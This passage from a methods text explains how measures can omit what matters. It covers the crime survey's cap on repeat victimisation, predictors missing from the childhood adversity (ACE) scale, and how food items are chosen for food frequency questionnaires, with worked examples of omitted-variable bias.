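The same example shows why ONS wanted a limit. The number of people in that situation who end up in a sample is partly luck. Without a limit, the first-year count would be 40 if the sample contained none of them and 240 if it contained four. With the limit, those counts would be 40 and 60. An ONS spokesman made this case in Police Professional's *CSEW cap masks true levels of violent crime*. He said that three respondents who suffered abuse every day could add a million crimes to the national estimate in one year, and that the next year's sample might include nobody like them. Readers would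 then see a huge fall in crime that had not happened.

### What happened when researchers removed the limit

Walby, Towers and Francis (2016), in *Is violent crime increasing or decreasing?*, went back to the survey's data for 1994 to 2013/14 and counted every violent incident respondents had reported, including assaults and sexual offences but not threats or robbery. They counted an answer of "too many to count" as 60 incidents, a figure from earlier research that drew partly on studies of women in refuges. To steady the results, they averaged each year's estimate with those for the years before and after.

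Victims reported long series in every survey year, with between 3.5% and 6.6% of the forms for violent crime recording more than five incidents. The same team had earlier found, in data for 2011–12, that counting every incident raised the estimate of violent crime by 60% overall, by 70% for violence against women and by 50% for violence against men (Lancaster University, 2015). The estimate rose by 70% for violence by partners and relatives, 100% for violence by acquaintances and 20% for violence by strangers.

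The trends changed too. Walby and colleagues fitted lines that could bend once, at whatever date suited the data best. These are the directions after the last bend, or over the whole period where there was none:

| Violent crime | Limit of five | All reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| All | falling | rising about 5% a year from 2008 |
| Against women | falling | rising about 14% a year from 2009 |
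| Against men | falling | falling about 3% a year |
| By partners and relatives | no significant change | rising about 14% a year from 2008 |
| By acquaintances | falling | no significant change |
| By strangers | falling | falling about 2% a year |

The number of women who were victims kept falling. Walby and colleagues infer that fewer women were suffering violence but that repeat victims were suffering more of it. They argue that a greater willingness to tell interviewers about violence can't explain the result, since that should have raised the number of victims too.

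The rise is less certain than the higher level. It rests on roughly five survey years after the bend, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger for violence against women than for violence as a whole. The paper is also unclear about whether the trends were calculated from three-year averages, as its main text says, or from yearly estimates, as a note under the results says. Neighbouring averages share two of their three years, so an analysis that treated them as independent would make the trends look more certain than they are.

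Averaging reduced the swings in the uncapped figures. The scatter of the uncapped yearly figures around a smooth trend was about four times that of the capped ones for all violence, and nine times for domestic violence against women. With three-year averages, it fell to half the capped yearly level for all violence and to slightly above the capped yearly level for domestic violence. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. If chance errors in different years are independent, averaging three years should cut their variance to a third, but the published measure of scatter fell to about an eighth. Because neighbouring averages move together, a flexible trend line can follow some of their random movement, which then no longer counts as scatter. ONS could also have averaged its capped figures, which would have smoothed them too.

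Still, the spokesman's example exaggerates the problem with removing the limit. People who suffer abuse every day would presumably answer "too many to count". If each of the three people filled in one form with that answer, and the statisticians counted it as 60 incidents, the three forms would add about 230,000 incidents to the national figure, using the average weight for 2013/14. That is a large change for a single year, but well short of a million, and a three-year average would reduce it to under 80,000.

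### The new limit of 2019

ONS consulted its users in 2016 and, in January 2019, replaced the limit of five with a separate limit for each type of crime. Each limit is set at the 98th percentile, the number of incidents that only about 2% of series exceed. Statisticians calculate the percentile from three years of data at a time and never set the limit below five. For most crimes the percentile is lower than five, so the limit is still five. For violence the limit has varied between 9 and 20.

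ONS (2019) reports that the new method raised the yearly estimates of violent incidents since March 2002 by between 6.4% and 31.6%. Estimates of total crime, excluding fraud and computer misuse, rose by an average of 2.8%. ONS concluded that the new estimates still showed crime peaking in 1995, falling for a long period and then becoming more stable. It did not remove the limit altogether because it might then have had to report rises and falls of 30% to 40% in violence that were not statistically significant.

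The conclusion is sound for total crime. Violence makes up only about 20% to 25% of the total without fraud, so a revision of this size could hardly have changed the overall trend. The evidence is weaker for violence, because ONS was mainly comparing one capped series with another. If both caps hide a rise among the most heavily victimised people, the two series can agree and both be wrong. ONS added that its new estimates usually fall within the margins of error of the uncapped ones, but those margins are too wide for this to show whether the rise that Walby and colleagues found was real.

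A limit that changes from year to year can also lower the count when victims report just as many crimes. Between the years ending March 2015 and March 2016, the limit for violence dropped from 20 to 14. Violence without injury fell by 6% in the new series but rose by 9% in the old one, though neither change was significant. ONS takes the difference as evidence that the new series follows repeat victimisation more closely, and on average it may. But if a woman reported 20 assaults in each year, all 20 would have been counted in the first year and only 14 in the second.

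### Who the new limit still hides

A limit that affects only one series in fifty can remove a large share of the incidents. Suppose 98 victims report an average of two incidents each and two victims report 60 each, making 316 in all. If the limit is 12 and only those two exceed it, the count drops to 220, a loss of about 30% of the incidents from changing the figures of 2% of the victims.

Walby, Francis and Phoenix (2026), in *Re-sexing violent crime*, estimate that the new limit reduces the recorded amount of violence against women by 39% and against men by 26%. For serious domestic violence, the reductions are 59% for women and 5% for men. The data cover non-fatal assaults in survey years 2001/02 to 2019/20, according to Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds* (2026).

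Without a limit, 45% of violent crime in the study is against women. Applying the two reductions to that split lowers women's share to about 40%. The limit therefore changes the overall shares only modestly, even though it removes more than half of the serious domestic violence against women. In ONS's own figures for domestic violence in the year ending March 2017, limits also lower women's share. Women accounted for 74% of incidents under the limit of five, 76% under the new limit and 84% with no limit. The reform closed only two points of the ten-point gap, though the margins of error for a single year are large.

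The 2026 study again recommends moving averages, this time over three or four years, in place of any limit. An average that includes the following year can't be calculated until a year later, and it blurs sudden changes. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for anyone who wants to know how much violence there is, or how to divide money between services for different victims, because a limit makes the estimates steady but too low. A reader who only wants to know whether total crime changed since last year has more reason to prefer the capped figure. ONS also publishes uncapped tables with margins of error, so researchers can use a different series for each purpose.

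Counting victims instead of incidents avoids the volatility, but it amounts to a limit of one incident per person. The government's main measure of progress towards halving violence against women and girls has this limit. It is the share of people who experienced domestic abuse, sexual victimisation or stalking in the past year, which was 12.8% of women in the year ending March 2026. The measure stays the same if an abuser attacks the same woman five times in a year instead of fifty.

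Removing the limit would still leave out violence that respondents never mention to an interviewer. The survey therefore also asks them about domestic and sexual violence privately, on a tablet. Among people aged 16 to 59 who privately reported being a victim of force in the year ending March 2018, only 12% had reported domestic violence in the face-to-face interview. The private questions cover a broader range of behaviour, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but reluctance to speak may hide more domestic violence than the limit does. The private answers can't simply replace the victim forms, because recent versions of the private questions don't separately count violent incidents. *Hidden victims* (Cooper and Obolenskaya, 2021) argues that the official measure of violent crime gives a skewed picture of who is most at risk, because it leaves out both these answers and sexual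 offences.

The survey samples only permanent residents of private households, so it excludes women in refuges, homeless people, prisoners and residents of care homes and student halls. A woman who moves into a refuge to escape a violent partner leaves the survey's population when she might have the most to report. Weighting can't correct for these exclusions, because it only makes the respondents resemble the household population. The survey also excludes homicide, because the victims can't be interviewed, and crimes against businesses.

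### Answers kept and questions never asked

When ONS changed the limit, it was able to revise its estimates back to 1981 because the stored forms still held the number of incidents each respondent had reported. Statisticians had applied the limit only when they calculated the totals, so ONS could apply a different rule to the original numbers, as Walby and colleagues had done outside ONS. But nobody can tell whether "too many to count" meant 100 attacks or 300, so ONS and the researchers each had to choose a number to replace it.

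For fraud before October 2015, the survey has no stored answers to recalculate, and few people could now say reliably whether someone misused their bank card in 1995. Official reports are a poor substitute because many victims never report the fraud. In the year ending June 2026, Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, less than a tenth of the 4.5 million frauds that the survey estimated. When ONS compared its old and new limits over the years since March 2002, it therefore had to leave fraud and computer misuse out of total crime to keep the years comparable.

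## A childhood adversity scale that omitted strong predictors

Bad experiences in childhood have no common unit, so researchers usually judge a list of them by how well it predicts outcomes such as illness or distress. The best-known list comes from the Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACE) Study, a survey of American adults in the 1990s. Almost none of the questions on that list cover life outside the home. Other researchers later found that they could explain much more of young people's distress by also asking about bullying, friendlessness and neighbourhood violence.

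### The original items

Felitti, Anda and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship of Childhood Abuse and Household Dysfunction to Many of the Leading Causes of Death*, posted a questionnaire to 13,494 people who had just had a check-up at a San Diego clinic of the health plan Kaiser Permanente. About 70% replied, and the analysis covers 8,056 of them, with an average age of 56. Seventeen questions about the first 18 years of life covered seven categories: psychological abuse, physical abuse, sexual abuse, violence against the mother, and living with someone who misused alcohol or drugs, was mentally ill or suicidal, or went to prison. Loncar (2026), in *Psychometric considerations of Adverse Childhood Experiences Questionnaire*, says the second revised version covers ten experiences, adding emotional neglect, physical neglect and the separation or divorce of the parents.

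The ACE score is the number of categories in which a person reports at least one experience. In the 1998 data, people with a score of four or more had about 12 times the odds of a suicide attempt, 7 times the odds of alcoholism and 1.6 times the odds of diabetes, compared with people who scored zero.

Felitti and colleagues took their questions from published surveys, such as the Conflict Tactics Scale for abuse and a national health survey for drinking and drug use. They had good reason to ask about the household as well as abuse, because earlier studies had usually looked at one type of abuse. If the abused children also lived with addiction or violence between adults, researchers who had not measured those things could wrongly blame the abuse for all the harm. But the paper does not describe any step where they compared a wider list of experiences to see which mattered most for health.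 They could therefore have made the same mistake, blaming experiences on their list for harm caused by ones they left out.

### What the revisions added

In *Improving the Adverse Childhood Experiences Study Scale*, Finkelhor, Shattuck and colleagues (2012) tested the list on 2,030 Americans aged 10 to 17 who had answered a 2008 telephone survey about violence. They used the answers to build close equivalents of the ten ACE items and select twenty other adversities. The outcome was a score from 28 questions about anger, depression, anxiety, dissociation and post-traumatic stress in the past month.

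They first predicted distress from the ten original items and basic demographics, then added the other twenty adversities. The table gives the regression coefficients, which appear to be standardised, judging by their size.

| Original item | Without the added adversities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Emotional abuse | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.12 | 0.12 |
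| Physical neglect | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Mental illness in the household | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Substance abuse in the household | 0.08 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Mother treated violently | 0.05 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Household member in prison | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Parents separated or divorced | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Victimisation by other children had a coefficient of 0.17, larger than that of any original item. The next largest coefficients among the added items were for parents who were always arguing (0.15), theft or vandalism (0.11), a bad accident or illness of someone close (0.10) and exposure to community violence (0.09). Having no good friends had a coefficient of 0.07, partly because only 1.8% of the sample had none. The coefficient implies about half a standard deviation more distress for them, compared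 with a third for victims of other children.

Finkelhor and colleagues then dropped the last four items in the table and added eight: the six adversities just mentioned, low socioeconomic status and below-average grades. The share of the variance in distress that the scale explained (R²) rose from 0.21 to 0.34. If distress and each scale's predictions were jointly normal, the original scale would correctly rank two randomly chosen young people by distress about 65% of the time, and the revised scale about 70%.

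The researchers chose the new items and measured the improvement in the same sample, so some of the gain could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of it, because later samples also showed gains. *A revised inventory of Adverse Childhood Experiences* (2015) used a new survey of 1,949 young people of the same ages. Peer victimisation, peer rejection and community violence again improved the prediction of mental health symptoms, while low socioeconomic status improved the prediction of physical health problems. In *Strengthening the predictive power of screening for adverse childhood experiences* (2020), Turner, Finkelhor and colleagues developed separate measures for two age groups. The new measures explained 43% of the variance in later trauma symptoms among 10- to 17-year-olds, compared with 26% for the original items. Among children aged 2 to 9, they explained 31%, compared with 18%.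 Family problems mattered more for the younger children, and peer and community violence mattered more for the older ones.

Researchers have been less consistent about what to remove. The 2012 scale and the later revision both have 14 items, but not the same 14. The revision, which *The relationship between adverse childhood experiences and emotional eating behaviors* applied to Chinese students in 2026, keeps all ten original items and adds peer victimisation, social exclusion, community violence and poverty. In *Childhood Adversity and Health in Emerging Adulthood*, also from 2026, witnessing domestic violence was among the experiences most consistently linked to depression and post-traumatic stress, even after adjusting for other adversities. The nearest item in the 2012 study, violence against the mother, had lost its predictive value. The emerging-adulthood study also found a consistent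 link for discrimination, which none of these scales includes.

The case for adding bullying depends on the outcome too. *Bullying as an Adverse Childhood Experience?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier review of 18 studies, ten of which assessed bullying. Bullying was associated with poor mental health independently of the other ACEs, but not with poor physical health. Felitti and colleagues wanted to explain disease in middle age, and their list may have omitted less of what predicts that disease than of what predicts teenage distress.

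### How an included item takes credit for a missing one

When a regression leaves out something that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included predictor, the estimate for that predictor absorbs part of the missing effect. Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. As an invented example, let x be a score for emotional abuse at home, z a score for bullying and y a child's distress, with the true relation

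y = 1x + 3z + e

where e stands for everything else and is unrelated to x and z. Abused children in this example also suffer more bullying, so z rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of x:

z = 0.5x + v

Here v is the part of bullying that has no relation to abuse. A researcher who never asked about bullying has to predict y from x alone. Putting the second equation into the first shows what the regression will find:

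y = 1x + 3(0.5x + v) + e = 2.5x + (3v + e)

The estimated effect of abuse is 2.5 instead of the true 1. The extra 1.5 is the effect of bullying (3) multiplied by the amount bullying rises with each unit of abuse (0.5). If either number were zero, there would be no bias. If bullying fell by a third of a point for each unit of abuse, the bias would be −1 and abuse would appear to do no harm.

Both conditions are plausible for childhood adversity. Among people in the 1998 study who reported any one category, 65% to 93% reported at least one other. In the 2012 results, adding the new adversities to the regression halved the coefficient for emotional abuse and reduced the coefficient for household substance abuse almost to zero. The coefficient for emotional neglect didn't change, so either emotional neglect was nearly unrelated to the new adversities or their effects on its coefficient cancelled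 out.

If the goal is only prediction, 2.5 is the right number. A child who scores one unit higher on abuse will be 2.5 points more distressed on average, because more bullying usually comes with the abuse. Leaving out bullying makes the predictions less accurate, since children with the same abuse score differ in how much bullying they suffer. If x and v each have a variance of 1 and e has a variance of 9, abuse alone explains 26% of the variance in distress, while abuse and bullying together explain 63%. The predictions also become biased where abuse and bullying no longer go together. In a school that has stopped bullying, for example, each unit of abuse adds only 1 point of distress.

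The error matters more to someone deciding what to change. A programme that lowers abuse by one unit without changing bullying will reduce distress by 1 point, not the 2.5 points the regression predicted. Lowering bullying by one unit would reduce distress by 3 points, but nobody could learn this from the researcher's data, which omit bullying.

This reasoning assumes that abuse and bullying merely occur together. If abuse makes children easier targets for bullies, preventing one unit of abuse also prevents half a unit of bullying, and distress falls by the full 2.5. The shorter regression then gives the total effect of abuse, while the longer one gives only the part that doesn't pass through bullying. Because the same figures fit both accounts, the fall from 0.16 to 0.08 for emotional abuse shows only that about half of its association with distress overlaps with the added adversities, not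 that the original scale exaggerated its harm.

### Predictors and causes

Finkelhor and colleagues distinguish two uses of an adversity scale. A doctor who wants to know which patients are likely to need help can use any strong predictor of distress. A government choosing what to prevent needs to know the causes, because removing something that merely predicts distress won't reduce it. Finkelhor and colleagues think the original scale clearly succeeds at the first task, but that people have mostly used it for the second, and its items may not all be causes.

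The same doubt applies to the added items. The survey recorded whether a child had good friends at the time of the interview, and distress in the month before. A depressed teenager may lose friends or get worse marks, so these items could improve the prediction by recording the effects of distress. Most of the answers also came from the young people, and someone who feels miserable may remember more arguments and insults. The rise in R² from 0.21 to 0.34 therefore doesn't mean that the missing adversities cause another 13% of distress.

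An item dropped from the scale can still be a cause of later problems. A parent's drinking might lead to neglect, constant arguments and violence, and it may then add nothing to the predictions of a regression that includes all three. Helping the parent to stop drinking could still prevent them. But Finkelhor and colleagues point out that both the drinking and the child's later problems may come from something nobody measured, such as the parent's poor self-control or genes that parent and child share. They would rather researchers tested prevention programmes than kept refining the list. They also argue that preventing sexual abuse would remain a priority even if it had little effect on adult health, because the abuse violates children's rights and causes suffering at the time.

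### Populations and individual patients

The original scale was a tool for population research, and it works fairly well as one. In *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health From Results of Adverse Childhood Experiences Screening*, Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues (2021) followed one group of people in Britain and another in New Zealand from birth or early childhood. In the British group, 56% of children with four or more ACEs had a mental health problem at 18, compared with 33% of those with none. Each additional ACE raised the risk by 14%, or by 10% after adjusting for sex, family circumstances and earlier health.

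Yet if one 18-year-old with a mental health problem and one without were picked at random, the one with the problem would have the higher childhood score only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. This is partly because the group with no ACEs was much larger than the group with four or more, so it contained more of the 18-year-olds with problems (216 against 146). A clinic that offered help only to children with high scores would miss all 216.

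Some health services screen patients with the score anyway. Anda, who helped lead the original study, objects to this with Porter and Brown in *Inside the Adverse Childhood Experience Score* (2020). They call the score a "relatively crude measure" and object to applying average risks from population studies to individuals. Blood pressure, by contrast, is measured on a standard scale with agreed thresholds. In their conclusions, reproduced in Westchester Libraries' *Are ACEs appropriate as a screening tool*, they criticise a Californian scheme that combines the score with a list of 35 health conditions to sort patients into three levels of risk. Many of those conditions usually have causes other than ACEs, so the scheme will overestimate the risk for some patients and underestimate it for others.

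Adding the missing items would solve only part of the problem. Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026), in *Debate*, note that common ACE measures still often omit peer victimisation, community violence, discrimination and poverty. They also object that the score weights every item equally and ignores how severe an experience was, how long it lasted and what support the child had. *Comparison of three models of adverse childhood experiences* (2018), a study of 23,850 children in state custody, found that entering the experiences separately explained more of the variance in symptoms than counting them did. Equal weights could be especially misleading in a longer scale. *Traumatic and Adverse Childhood Experiences and Developmental Differences in Psychiatric Risk* reports that peer aggression and family conflict were associated with growing psychological problems in early adolescence, while community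 threat and poverty were associated with declining ones. A count that adds a point for each would treat all four as if they were associated with change in the same direction.

Leaving out these adversities can also mislead population research when they are more common in some groups than in others. *Patterns of Adverse Childhood Experiences from a Longitudinal South African Community Sample* points out that the original respondents were mostly white and middle-class, and researchers now question whether the ten items are adequate where poverty and crime are widespread. If two districts have the same average ACE score but children in only one regularly witness shootings, the score will make their childhoods look equally hard.

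## Food questionnaires that choose items by their share of intake

Researchers who study diet have an advantage over those who study childhood adversity, because they can add up what all foods supply in the same unit, such as milligrams of iron. Since the 1980s they have chosen questionnaire items by estimating how much of a nutrient each food supplies and including the largest contributors.

A *food frequency questionnaire* is a fixed list of foods on which people mark how often they usually eat each one. The researcher multiplies each answer by a portion size and the food's nutrient content, then adds up the results. The main alternatives are open-ended. In a diet record, people write down everything they eat, and in a 24-hour recall, an interviewer asks about everything they ate the day before. Both can capture any food, but they cover only a few days and cost more to collect. A questionnaire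 can cover a month or a year, provided the right foods are on the list.

That list has to represent thousands of foods. *Getting the food list 'right'* (Bell, Coates and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 223 questionnaires that listed between 5 and 350 foods, with an average of 79. A questionnaire with a narrow purpose can use a short list. One for older people in Scotland had eleven items because it measured only calcium and vitamin D.

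### Ranking foods by their contribution

In 1986, the American epidemiologist Gladys Block and her colleagues published the standard method for building such a list from data, now called *contribution analysis*. Wakimoto and Block applied it again in *A revision of the Block Dietary Questionnaire and database* (1998), using a newer national survey in which 20,050 adults described what they had eaten in the previous 24 hours.

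The answers contained 4,312 food codes. The researchers first merged similar ones, such as 29 codes for green beans, which left just over 200 foods. For each nutrient, they then calculated

share of a food = amount of the nutrient that everyone got from that food / amount that everyone got from all foods

For each nutrient, the researchers sorted the foods from the largest share of intake to the smallest and kept them until the shares added up to 90%. A food kept for any nutrient became a candidate for the questionnaire. The final version had 109 items, which supplied at least 90% of every nutrient in the survey's database.

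The answer options can also leave out intake. Pumpkin pie is so rich in beta-carotene that eating it a few times a year makes a considerable difference to total intake, but a form whose lowest option above "never" is once a month can't record this. Wakimoto and Block therefore added the option "a few times per year".

### Selecting foods that people eat in different amounts

Many researchers use these questionnaires to compare the health of people with high and low intakes. A food that everyone eats in equal amounts doesn't help to tell these people apart. Researchers therefore often add a second method, *stepwise regression*. It starts with the food that explains most of the variance in total intake between people, then adds whichever food explains most of what is left, and stops when the foods together explain 90% of the variance (an R² of 0.90).

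The two methods can choose quite different foods. In this invented population, people get iron from only five foods, and how much they get from one is unrelated to how much they get from the others. One person in ten gets 4 mg a day from liver, and the rest never eat it.

| Food | Average iron per day | Share of intake | Standard deviation between people | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
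| Rice | 4.5 mg | 45% | 0.3 mg | 4% |
| Beans | 3.0 mg | 30% | 0.9 mg | 33% |
| Leafy greens | 1.6 mg | 16% | 0.3 mg | 4% |
| Eggs | 0.5 mg | 5% | 0.1 mg | under 1% |
| Liver | 0.4 mg | 4% | 1.2 mg | 59% |

Contribution analysis selects rice, beans and greens, which supply 91% of the iron but explain only 41% of the variance. Stepwise regression selects liver and beans, which explain 92% of the variance but supply only 34% of the iron. The regression selects liver first, although it supplies the least iron, and leaves out rice, which supplies the most. Researchers who want both the level and the ranking of intake to be accurate usually merge the two lists. In this example, the merged list includes every food except eggs and covers 95% of the iron and over 99% of the variance.

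Bell and colleagues merged the lists in this way to make a food list for household expenditure surveys in rural Bangladesh. Governments mainly use these surveys to measure poverty and calculate price indices, but they could also show what people eat. The data were 24-hour recalls from 6,374 households, covering 288 foods. Of these, 211 were each eaten by fewer than 2% of households, so the researchers grouped the rare foods with similar ones, leaving 94 items. On average, it took 23 items to supply 90% of a nutrient and 10 to explain 90% of the variance. Merging the lists for energy and five nutrients gave a final list of 59 items.

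Rice supplied over 70% of the energy in Bangladesh and also explained most of the variance, so intake of the largest contributor can vary more between people than it does in the invented table. Organ meat ranked tenth as a source of vitamin A but fourth in the regression. Potatoes and lentils were among the main sources of energy, but the regression excluded them because they explained almost no variance beyond what the other foods explained. In real diets the amounts of different foods are correlated, so a food can vary a good deal between people and still add little to a regression.

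Selection by variance does not always give a shorter list than contribution analysis. In *Development and Validation of a Food Frequency Questionnaire*, a Korean study of cancer patients' diets, selection by variance gave 36 dishes for energy and 19 for fat, while contribution analysis gave 19 for energy and 31 for fat.

The 90% threshold is a convention. *Development and validation of a food frequency questionnaire (FFQ)*, a study of schoolchildren in Cambodia, used 80% of intake and kept 101 of 595 foods at that step. In *Development of a Multilingual Web-Based Food Frequency Questionnaire for Adults in Switzerland*, Pannen, Gassmann and colleagues (2023) began with foods that explained 80% of the variance, which gave 69 questions. Raising the threshold to 90% gave 83. They selected foods by variance alone and then checked the coverage of intake, which ranged from 91% for vitamin C to 96%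 for protein. Selecting by variance rather than intake therefore made less difference in Switzerland than it might have.

### Vitamin B1 and the athletes' supplements

*Development and validation of a food frequency questionnaire for Japanese athletes (FFQJA)* (Ishikawa-Takata, Okamoto and Taguchi, 2021) describes a questionnaire in which the gap was much wider. It was based on the diet records of 440 athletes, which listed 1,220 foods, drinks and supplements. The researchers grouped these into 103 items, used both selection methods, removed seasonings and added a few foods that often come up in nutritional advice, such as nuts and crisps. This gave 66 items, with 62 in the main list and four in separate questions.

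| | Items supplying 90% of intake | Items explaining 90% of variance | R² with 66 items | R² with 62 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 36 | 12 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Iron | 39 | 19 | 0.979 | 0.867 |
| Vitamin C | 16 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.942 |
| Vitamin B2 | 30 | 6 | 0.991 | 0.665 |
| Vitamin B1 | 28 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.450 |

(In their discussion, the researchers say that the regression chose 15 items for vitamin B1, which conflicts with the 3 in their results.)

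Without the four separate items (supplements, minor cereals, sesame and soymilk), the list misses more than half of the variance in vitamin B1, although it loses almost nothing for energy. Ishikawa-Takata and colleagues do not say which of the four matters for vitamin B1, but it is most likely supplements. The researchers link minor cereals and soymilk to iron and carbohydrate, and fewer than 30 athletes had consumed them. Sesame contributed calcium and iron, but the average amount was only 2.5 g. A vitamin tablet can contain many times as much vitamin B1 as a day's food, so a few athletes who take one can account for most of the variance. The R² also fell sharply for vitamin B2, which many of the same tablets contain.

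The way the researchers calculated shares may have widened the gap between 28 items and 3. Block's formula takes each food's share of the whole group's intake, while theirs averages the food's share of each athlete's intake. Suppose ten athletes each get 1 mg of vitamin B1 from food and one of them also takes a 19 mg tablet. The tablet supplies 66% of the group's vitamin B1, but its average share is only 9.5%, because it supplies 95% of one athlete's intake and none of the other nine's. The average describes the typical athlete's diet better, but it understates how much a large source that few people use contributes to the group's intake.

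The researchers separated supplements from the main list because products differ too much for one standard nutrient content to fit them all. The athletes instead wrote down which supplements they took, how often and how much. A researcher who used only the 62 fixed items to save time would lose this information.

### Three diets in one questionnaire

*Development of a Semi-Quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire to Assess the Dietary Intake* (Neelakantan, Whitton and colleagues, 2016) describes a questionnaire for Singapore's population, which had to cover Chinese, Malay and Indian cuisines. The researchers collected two 24-hour recalls from each of 805 people, sorted the reported foods into 272 groups, and made a separate list for each ethnic group before combining the lists. The final questionnaire has 163 items, which account for at least 95% of the intake of energy and of every nutrient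 examined. An interviewer needs about 45 minutes to complete it.

A single national list could have been shorter, but it might have omitted foods that matter to a minority. Dhal, a lentil stew, supplies 9% of the fibre that Indian Singaporeans eat, and 47% of them had eaten it during the two days, compared with 1% of the group that ate it least. Indians make up about 9% of the population, so if the three groups eat similar amounts of fibre, dhal supplies only around 1% of the country's total. Wakimoto and Block likewise analysed white and African American respondents separately, because they thought the earlier version could have missed foods important to African Americans by including too few of these respondents in its sample.

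The Singapore list explains 89% of the variance in energy and 66% of the variance in fibre, but the fibre figure is not comparable with the higher figures from Japan because the regressions used different predictors. In Japan and Bangladesh, the researchers predicted total intake of a nutrient from the amount of that nutrient in each food. These amounts add up to the total, so a regression that includes every food must have an R² of 1. Neelakantan and colleagues predicted intake from the grams of each food group that people ate. Foods within a group differ in fibre, so even all 272 groups explained only 74% of the variance. Shortening the list therefore accounts for only eight percentage points of the 34-point shortfall from 100%.

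Using grams can also lead to selecting foods that contain none of the nutrient. Among Indian Singaporeans, innards came second in the regression for fibre and raised R² from 0.26 to 0.39, although they supplied 0.00% of the fibre. Neelakantan and colleagues attribute this to large differences in how much people ate. But innards contain no fibre, so they probably entered the regression because the few people who ate them got unusual amounts of fibre from other foods. As with the childhood adversities, an item can improve a prediction without contributing to the outcome.

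### Too few days and the wrong season

Selecting foods by variance requires more days of records per person than contribution analysis does. In the invented population, one person in ten eats liver every day. Suppose instead that everyone eats it every tenth day. One-day records would still show 4 mg of iron from liver for one person in ten, and the regression would again put liver first. Over a month, however, everyone would eat the same amount of liver. The share of intake, 4%, is correct in both cases. Ishikawa-Takata and colleagues used one day per athlete and Bell and colleagues one day per household, so their lists of foods that explain variance partly reflect what people happened to eat that day. Neelakantan and colleagues had two days per person and still advise more caution about the variance than about the shares.

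Both methods can only rank foods that appear in the records. The recalls in Bangladesh ran from October to March, and only 0.03% of households reported mangos, so mangos did not make the list. A food must also supply one of the nutrients the researchers chose. Bananas and citrus fruit dropped out in Bangladesh, probably because the analysis did not include potassium or vitamin C. When Pannen and colleagues tested the first, shorter version of the Swiss questionnaire on 89 adults, the participants named about 40 missing foods. The researchers added some items and a text field at the end for anything else people usually ate. Respondents can use this field to report foods they notice are missing, but researchers need other checks to find contributors that no record contains.

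The ranking also depends on how researchers group the foods. Neelakantan and colleagues left canned fruit off their list because it supplied too little as a separate group. They point out that the list would have covered it if they had counted it as fruit from the start.

### Old lists and other people's lists

A food list reflects what people ate when researchers collected the records. The Swiss data came from 2014 and 2015, before plant-based milk became popular, so Pannen and colleagues added it by hand. The Nurses' Health Study, a long-running American study, expanded its list from 116 items in 1984 to about 130 in 1986 and has continued to update it, according to *Categorising ultra-processed foods in large-scale cohort studies*.

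Updating a food list makes it harder to compare the same people's diets over time. Researchers in a Potsdam study cut their list from 149 items to 105, keeping those that explained the most variance and adding newer foods. *Longitudinally changed diet quality scores and their association with type 2 diabetes* reports that they then had to correct for systematic differences between the two versions. Food lists do not always become outdated quickly, though. *Dietary sources of nutrients among US adults, 1994 to 1996* reports that Americans' sources of nutrients were similar to those in 1989 to 1991, despite some shifts, such as from margarine to oil.

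The foods a questionnaire needs to include can differ more between places than over a few years. *Geographical Variation in Nutrient Intake between Urban and Rural Areas* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2007) describes separate food lists for the city of Nanjing and rural Huai'an, both in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The city list needed 117 items and the rural list 76. City residents got most of their fat from vegetable oils, with salad oil and soybean oil alone supplying 39%. In Huai'an, lard supplied 46% of fat and pork another 16%. A questionnaire without lard could work well in Nanjing but miss almost half the fat people eat in Huai'an.

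### Complete lists, inaccurate answers

The R² of a food list measures how well the list would predict total intake if everyone reported what they ate exactly. For energy, the 62 items in the Japanese questionnaire reached an R² of 0.98, or a correlation of 0.99 with total intake. Ishikawa-Takata and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to 78 other athletes, who also kept diet records for the following two weeks. The correlation between the questionnaire and the records was 0.52 for energy, and the median over all nutrients was 0.41. Some athletes may have changed their diet in between, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.99 to 0.52. When 36 of them answered the questionnaire again, the median correlation with their first answers was 0.65, higher than the 0.41 with the diet records.

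Some of the error came from foods that people can't report. The researchers left out soy sauce, stock and other seasonings because athletes who don't cook wouldn't know how much they ate. The median intake of seasonings was 247 g a day in the diet records and 27 g in the questionnaire. The researchers had to estimate cooking oil from answers about fried food, stews and dressings, and these estimates had a slightly negative correlation with the records.

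Adding items can introduce errors. Earlier versions of Block's questionnaire asked separately about whole milk, 2% milk and skimmed milk, and some people may have counted the same glass two or three times. Wakimoto and Block replaced the three items with one question about milk of any kind and a follow-up about the type.

The records used to make the lists contain errors too. Ishikawa-Takata and colleagues cite a review which found that athletes' reported energy intake is typically 19% lower than the energy they use. Such under-reporting affects the totals more than the choice of foods. If people leave out a fifth of everything they eat, each food's share and the list stay the same, but every estimate of intake is a fifth too low. If they mostly forget snacks and drinks, those foods fall in the ranking. Neelakantan and colleagues think that such omissions would have to be common and severe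 before a key food dropped off the list.

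## Methods for finding what a measure leaves out

Contribution analysis can rank only the foods, or other contributors, that someone has already recorded, so researchers need other checks to find the rest. The easiest check requires a list and a few experts, and researchers can run it before they write any questions. Later checks need rough estimates, a second measurement of the whole, or recorded events and scores.

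### Mapping items to an outside list

Researchers begin with a description of the domain from a source other than the instrument. For a school test they can use the curriculum, and for an employment test a job analysis, which lists the tasks a job involves. The council with the lamp questionnaire could use a list of household energy uses from national statistics. Experts then match each question to a part of the domain, and any part without questions may be an omission. All the council's questions would go under lighting and none under heating. *Unified validity and threats*, a textbook chapter, recommends such an outline because it makes missing content easy to see.

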